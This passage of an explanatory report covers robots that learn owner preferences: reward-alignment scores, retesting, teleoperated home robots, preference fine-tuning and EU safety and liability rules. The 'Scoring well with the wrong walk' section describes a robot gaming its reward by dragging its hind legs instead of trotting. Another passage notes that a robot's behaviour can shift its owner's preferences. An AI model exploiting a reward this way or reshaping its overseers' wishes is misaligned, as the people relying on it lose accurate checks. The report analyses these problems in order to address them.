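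If a safe trip is always available, the car takes it, so a test of its best behaviour finds nothing wrong. The score reveals a fault that would matter only when the road is icy. But it counts every pair equally, so a reward function that only swapped two harmless options would also get 0.67. Developers should therefore check which pairs are wrong as well as the total.

Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning, the training of machines by reward, used the score to choose between pairs of reward functions for a simple grid game. They picked the one that trained better behaviour 93 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent when they saw only the reward functions. They also reported a lower workload. However, the "expert" ranking came from the game's measure of success, so the study shows only that the score is useful when the ranking is right. Muslimani and colleagues acknowledge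 that a ranking that doesn't reflect what the person believes could mislead the developer.

In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 other practitioners set eight weights from scratch for *Lunar Lander*. The preferences this time came from a real person, though that person was one of the researchers. Spacecraft trained on the resulting reward functions landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time when the practitioners had seen the score and 20 per cent when they had not. The difference was statistically significant, but the group without the score had only five people, and one complete success and four complete failures would produce the same average. Workload was about 30 per cent lower with the score. Even so, people who had it adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others, and few owners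 of a coffee robot would make that many adjustments.

The researchers therefore also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the score directly. In three standard simulated tasks, these models did at least as well as models trained in the usual way. But a high score on the training comparisons is then no longer independent evidence that the reward is right, so a tester would have to keep some comparisons out of training.

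### When to test again

A robot that keeps learning can pass a test and later fail it. McKinlay and colleagues conclude that systems need regular reassessment as people's values change, but that it is unclear how often, and that checking raises concerns about privacy and mental effort. A fixed timetable is probably the wrong approach, because some changes are much easier to test for than others.

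When only the robot has changed, the person's saved answers are still valid. The robot can retake the test after every update without anyone's help, and go back to its earlier weights if it fails. For example, if it misreads a push and its clearance weight drops from 1.5 to 0.9, it will refuse a delay of one unit, and the test will detect the error. A new table or feature is harder to deal with because the old questions may not cover the trade-offs it creates. The person then has to answer a few more.

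The saved answers go out of date when the person's preferences change. If the owner's clearance weight rises from 2.5 to 3.5, they will now accept a delay of three units. The robot, whose weight is still 1.5, refuses that delay and still passes the old test. One safeguard that takes little effort would be to repeat an old question now and then, ask it again if the answer has changed, and redo the whole test only if the person gives the new answer again. A legal conformity check on the product can't detect such a change, because it doesn't track what an individual owner wants.

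New answers from the owner also can't show why the owner's preferences changed. If the robot has made a hundred risky deliveries without a spill, and this has led the owner to stop caring about the laptop, the robot will pass a new test even though its own behavior caused the change.

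## Robots in homes and workplaces

In most experiments so far, one person taught one robot for an hour or two, on a task chosen by researchers. A robot in a home or factory works for years among several people, some of whom never taught it anything. Many robots that companies are building for these places run on large pretrained models, which have no list of weights for an owner to read. In some services available by late 2026, a person in another building steers the robot.

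### Who operates the robot

Tau Robotics, a startup, began offering selected applicants in San Francisco home cleaning by humanoid robots for $30 an hour, according to ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026). By September it had a waiting list, according to Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026). *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reports that a person at a central location operates each robot with help from AI, and that the company usually sends two robots per visit.

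Other companies rely on people too. When 1X opened orders for its NEO humanoid in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, it told buyers that its staff could remotely guide the robot through chores it couldn't yet do on its own. In Shenzhen, a cleaning robot that tidies shoes, toys and tabletops arrives with a professional cleaner, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *China’s first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* (2026).

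Having a human operate the robot avoids several difficulties with reward inference. An operator who hears "mind the laptop, it has my thesis on it" needs no feature for distance to the laptop, and can ask what the customer meant. But the customer's satisfaction then doesn't show that the robot inferred anything. The customer's wishes also carry over to the next visit only if someone records them or the same operator returns. Control is another problem, since people who imagined owning a human-operated robot in a study by Yang, Patel and colleagues felt little sense of agency.

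### The hundred households in Wuhan

In June 2026, a company in Wuhan announced that it would lend 100 of its SeeLight S1 humanoid robots to households for free, starting in the third quarter, according to People's Daily Online's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026). The robots are meant to work by themselves. More than 2,000 messages came from people who wanted to take part, including a couple aged 75 who struggled with cooking and cleaning.

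There is no public sign that this trial had begun by early December. The reports are easy to misread because they use the number 100 for two different things. *全国首个家庭通用机器人在武汉开启体验* (武, 2026), a China News Service report from June, says that the first 100 robots were already in residential communities for testing, and that the company also planned 100 free places for households with children, older people or pets. *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes the flat where reporters saw the robot as a model apartment. *媒体聚焦丨红星美凯龙携手拾光 SeeLight，让通用机器人离“家”更近一步* (中华网, 2026), a company promotion from August, says only that the robot has started work in one residential community.

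In one demonstration, a reporter asked a robot for bread and microwaved chicken wings, and the food reached the table in under eight minutes. The robot could do seven chores, including washing dishes and folding clothes. Heating food alone takes more than ten steps, and the developers trained the robot on each step over a thousand times.

The company's head of research says that the robot "keeps learning through daily use", but from the details given, this doesn't seem to include learning a family's preferences. Users who move their furniture can tell the robot to relearn its surroundings, which updates its map. The company also plans to collect data from consenting households to find faults and improve the product. This could make every SeeLight S1 better at loading a dishwasher without teaching any of them how one family likes it loaded.

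*给“机器人进家”多点耐心* (央广网, 2026), a November commentary from the overseas edition of People's Daily, asks the public for patience. It says robots often fail in real homes, and that even bringing someone a glass of water involves recognising, grasping, steering and handing over, where a mistake at any step can hurt somebody. It recommends starting with simple chores and keeping a one-touch off switch and a way for a person to take over.

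### A robot with no weights to read

The robot arm in the mug example has an explicit reward, with one weight for clearance from the laptop and another for speed. A vision-language-action model has nothing comparable. It takes camera images and an instruction, and produces the next second or so of motion. Developers usually train it on recorded demonstrations by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers to reduce

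loss = −average of log P(demonstrated motion | images, instruction)

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to what the demonstrators did, whether or not they did what anyone wanted. The choice of recordings is therefore the nearest thing to an objective for the robot's behavior. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 recordings of someone carrying a mug past a laptop, and in 700 of them the mug goes straight over the keyboard. A model that fits the data perfectly gives that route a probability of 0.7. If the robot always takes the most probable route, it carries the mug over the keyboard every time, although nobody decided that laptops don't matter.

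An owner's preferences can still enter such a robot in several ways.

An owner can tell a robot to "take the coffee round the laptop". This works if the robot's training data connected such phrases with suitable motions, but the owner has to repeat the request each time, and the request doesn't specify how long a detour is acceptable.

The robot can save the request as a text note and add it to later instructions. A note is the easiest form of learned preference to check, since the owner can read, edit or delete it, but the model may not follow it. Notes can also conflict, as "keep drinks away from electronics" and "be quick in the mornings" do at breakfast. Unless the notes are weighted, the model has to settle the conflict in a way that nobody can look up.

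**Fine-tuning.** The developer can train the model further on the owner's corrections or comparisons. In one common method for comparisons, direct preference optimization, the reward exists only as a change in probabilities:

implied reward = k × log(probability after / probability before) + a constant

Here k sets how far training may move the model from its original behaviour. Suppose k is 1 and fine-tuning raises the probability of the long route from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers that of the short route from 0.7 to 0.4. The log probability of the long route rises by log 2, or 0.69, and that of the short route falls by 0.56, so the implied reward favours the long route by 1.25. Under the noisily rational model with β at 1, a person with that reward would choose the long route 78 per cent of the time. A developer can calculate how the fine-tuned model ranks two routes this way, but the calculation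 doesn't show whether the laptop, the person's face or something else in the picture accounts for the ranking.

A language model can turn the owner's request into a reward function, a program that scores the robot's behaviour, and the robot can practise in simulation until it scores well. This brings back an explicit reward that people can read, but also the risk that the reward omits something the owner cares about.

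### Scoring well with the wrong walk

Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, give an example of this last risk. A four-legged robot that should trot may learn to pull itself forward with its front legs while its hind legs drag. If the program mainly rewards forward motion, the robot scores well even though it isn't trotting. The researchers call the difference between the requested and learned behaviour the behavioural gap.

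The ROOT system searches for a better reward in a loop. A language model writes a reward program, and a simulated robot trains on it from scratch. A second model analyses videos of the result and describes what is wrong. The system saves the program, the trained behaviour and the criticism in a tree of past attempts. To choose what to try next, one copy of the language model proposes a change, another criticises the proposal, and a third picks which earlier reward to revise. Keeping the whole tree lets ROOT return to a partly successful reward when later changes make things worse.

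Sadikoglu and colleagues compared ROOT with five other ways of generating rewards on seven movement tasks. ROOT averaged 4.14 out of 5 on a video model's score for how well the behaviour matched the request, compared with 3.56 for the baselines. Human judges preferred ROOT's behaviour in 51 to 63 per cent of comparisons, the low end being barely above chance. Simulator measurements sometimes conflicted with the video model's scores, as the table shows for some of the tasks.

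| Requested movement | Method | Video model's score (out of 5) | Simulator's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Trot | Language2Reward | 4.61 | 9.8% |
| Sideways crab crawl | ROOT | 4.44 | 47.7% |
| Sideways crab crawl | Text2Reward | 2.72 | 65.2% |
| Spider creep | ROOT | 3.89 | 35.5% |
| Spider creep | LAPP | 3.89 | 54.4% |

The two trots looked almost equally good on video, but one nearly failed the simulator's test. That test multiplies scores for staying upright, keeping to the requested speed, coordinating the feet and moving smoothly, so one bad score can ruin the total. A video model therefore can't replace measurement, and developers still need someone who knows what the request meant. Training is also slow. Each candidate reward needed at least 20 million simulated steps, so this is a tool for developers, not a way for owners to correct a robot's behavior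 the same day.

Pretrained models have the earlier problems in other forms. A pretrained model's training data includes laptops, phones and candles, so the model is more likely than a robot with four features to be able to represent an owner's concern. But the owner can no longer check a list of features and notice that the laptop is missing. The owner's corrections are as ambiguous as before, and a model with billions of parameters can misinterpret them in many more ways. Someone could try to infer the robot's reward from its behaviour, but several rewards would fit that behaviour, just as they do with people.

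### Judging what could hurt someone

Pretrained models have general knowledge about danger, which a robot with four weights lacks. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues tested this knowledge in *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). Their benchmark, ASIMOV, uses hospital injury reports and images of real scenes to create situations in which a robot's action might be undesirable, then checks whether a model's judgement agrees with people's. A model given rules of conduct generated from such data agreed with people most often, at 84.3 per cent, ahead of models given no rules or rules written by people.

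That leaves disagreement in about one case in six. A robot in late 2026 could probably do better, because the figure dates from early 2025 and much stronger models have come out since. Even a perfect score would cover only harms that most people recognise. A robot could correctly identify hot coffee as a scalding risk but have no information that its owner's left hand has no feeling and won't pull away.

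### Grouping people who want similar things

Regulation gives manufacturers a reason not to train a robot separately for each owner. In the United States, powered medical exoskeletons, which help people walk, need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Repeating this for each user's learned behaviour would be very expensive. But a single behaviour for everyone ignores their differences. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called PREC, which learns one reward for each of a small number of groups of users.

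PREC needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each short stretch of motion, and different users can label different stretches. It works in three stages:

1. It pools everyone's recorded motion, without the labels, and trains a network to predict how the robot's state will change next. This gives a shared description of motion that labelling mistakes can't distort.
2. It assigns each user to the group whose reward best explains their labels, retrains each group's reward, and repeats. A user's labels count fully in their own group and at 5 per cent in the others, which keeps very small groups from fitting a handful of labels too closely.
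3. It trains one behaviour for each group from the recorded data.

Assigning a user to a group uses Bayes' rule. Suppose a user has labelled three motions, and group A's reward gives those labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, whose product is 0.504. Group B's reward gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, whose product is 0.12. With equal priors, the probability that the user belongs in group A is 0.504 / 0.624, or about 0.81.

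Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four standard simulated walking and running robots, with 30 artificial users who each labelled 50 or 100 motions. Each user weighted three qualities, such as stability and energy use, and labelled a motion good if its weighted score was above 0.5. With three or five groups and no labelling errors, PREC produced higher satisfaction than either a single shared behaviour or separate behaviours for each user, both on average and among the worst-off 30 per cent. This mostly held when the researchers corrupted 16 or 28 per cent of the labels.

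The worst-off users still got much less, as the scores below show. They are averages over versions with two, three and five groups.

| Simulated robot | All users | Worst-off 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.798 | 0.574 |
| Hopper | 0.766 | 0.585 |
| Walker2d | 0.577 | 0.481 |
| Ant | 0.468 | 0.165 |

With Ant, even the average is below the 0.5 that users required to call a motion good, and the worst-off 30 per cent of users get about a third of that average. These are nine people, so their average could also hide one person whom the robot serves far worse. A user who fits no group is still assigned to the one that best explains their labels, even if it explains them poorly.

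The case for groups also depends on how many labels each user is willing to provide. On Hopper, separate behaviours did better on average once each user had supplied 500 labels. With very few labels, a single shared behaviour was best or nearly best for the worst-off users, which weakens the claim that grouping protects minorities. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work, and they didn't test whether a regulator would accept five validated behaviours more readily than 30.

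### One mug and three people

Grouping works when each person has their own exoskeleton, but it doesn't determine what a shared robot should do when the people around it disagree. Standard methods treat such disagreement as noise. If half of a household's answers favour clearance and half favour speed, a single reward fitted to all of them will give little weight to either.

Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, treat disagreement between people as information. Their method, P3L, finds the few directions along which the differences between chosen and rejected motions vary most. One direction might run from cautious to fast. A new user then compares some motions, and the answers determine how much weight each direction gets for that user. The original data doesn't need to record who gave which answer. This would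 suit a family robot that can't tell who pushed it, but P3L has so far only adapted to one chosen person at a time, in simulation.

When there is one mug and three people, the robot has to choose a single route. Suppose it knows how much each person would like each of two possible routes.

| | Owner | Partner | Visitor | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, close to the visitor | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.2 |
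| Wide route | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

A robot that maximises the average score takes the short route, while one that protects the least satisfied person takes the wide one. Kim and colleagues also report the geometric mean, which penalises inequality less severely than using only the lowest score. It is higher for the wide route (0.59) than for the short one (0.56). The robot cannot infer which measure to use from the behaviour of these three people.

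In practice the robot has no scores for the visitor, because the visitor has taught it nothing. If it counts only people who have taught it, the short route scores best on every measure. P3L can't help until the visitor answers some questions. With no labels, every group explains the visitor equally well, so PREC would fall back on its prior and treat the visitor as a member of whichever group that prior makes most likely. That is a bad way to decide how close hot coffee should come to a stranger's face, though it may be a reasonable guess about taste. A fixed minimum distance that teaching can't reduce would protect visitors better. Kalra and colleagues cite work by Lin and Brown on finding safety principles that a crowd shares, which could help set such limits.

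In a factory, the employer fixes the task and much of the workflow, so the robot has less to infer. It still has to learn how to work next to a particular person, such as how high to hold a part and how fast to hand it over. The employer may want a faster pace than the worker finds comfortable. If three shifts share an arm that learns from people pushing it, its behaviour will also drift towards whoever pushes it most often. Reward inference can't determine which settings should belong to the worker, so the workplace has to decide.

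### What the law requires of a machine that keeps learning

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. It contains specific requirements for machines with what it calls self-evolving behaviour. Among other things:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards from changes in behaviour that it intends and can foresee when it sells the machine.
- The control system must not let the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
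- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Software that performs safety functions must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep these data for a year.
- Where relevant, the machine must tell its operators in an understandable way what it is going to do and why.

The last requirement comes close to the argument's fifth premise, that people can see and correct what the robot has inferred. But the requirement concerns planned actions, so a robot could announce "taking the short route to save time" without revealing how little weight it gives the laptop. The limit on tasks and movement wouldn't protect the laptop either, because the arm is normally allowed to move through the space above the keyboard.

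An independent body must assess machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. A model of an owner's preferences that only chooses among routes already approved by a separate safety system would probably not count as performing a safety function. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep the preference model separate from the safety system. The separation would also stop a robot that misreads a push from bringing a mug closer to someone's face.

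Some home robots may fall outside the Regulation, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use that come under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. It is debatable whether a humanoid that folds laundry is such an appliance. This exemption would not cover the same robot in a factory.

The technical standard ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, while ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants and machines that help people move. ISO 13482 treats a robot's wrong decisions as a hazard. Both standards can make a collision less likely or less harmful, but neither offers a way to check whether a robot has learned what its owner wants.

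### Who answers for a learned preference

Suppose an owner has repeatedly pushed a robot's arm to correct its movements, and the robot has learned to carry coffee quickly and close to people. It then scalds a visitor. The owner taught the robot this preference, the manufacturer built a robot that could learn it, and a remote operator may have been steering at the time.

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, a manufacturer is liable for injuries that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer wasn't negligent. Software counts as a product. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer therefore can't escape liability just by showing that the robot was harmless when it left the factory. If owners can teach a robot arm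 to bring hot coffee dangerously close to people's faces, a court could well find that the public was entitled to expect a limit on how close it could come.

The Directive also protects people who never bought or taught the robot. If a defect and the owner's careless teaching together injure a visitor, the owner's fault does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the visitor. The manufacturer may be able to recover some of the compensation from the owner under national law. If the owner is injured, however, a court may reduce or refuse compensation because of the owner's own fault.

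Compensation for property damage is less certain. If a robot spills coffee on a keyboard while taking the short route its owner taught it, the owner may have no claim, because a robot that follows its owner's preference isn't obviously defective. The Directive also doesn't cover property used exclusively for work, so an office laptop might not qualify even if the robot was defective. If a remote operator made the mistake, the claim would more naturally concern the service than the product, and would fall under contract and negligence law.

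All of this depends on finding out why the arm took that route. With explicit weights, an investigator can replay the pushes and see which ones lowered the weight on distance. With a fine-tuned model, there may be no such record unless the manufacturer has kept the corrections and each earlier version. The commentary on 央广网 calls for responsibility to be settled in advance for cases such as a robot that fails to report an older person's fall or whose misjudgement delays help. For a robot that learns, that would have to include settling who keeps the record of what it was taught, and for how long.
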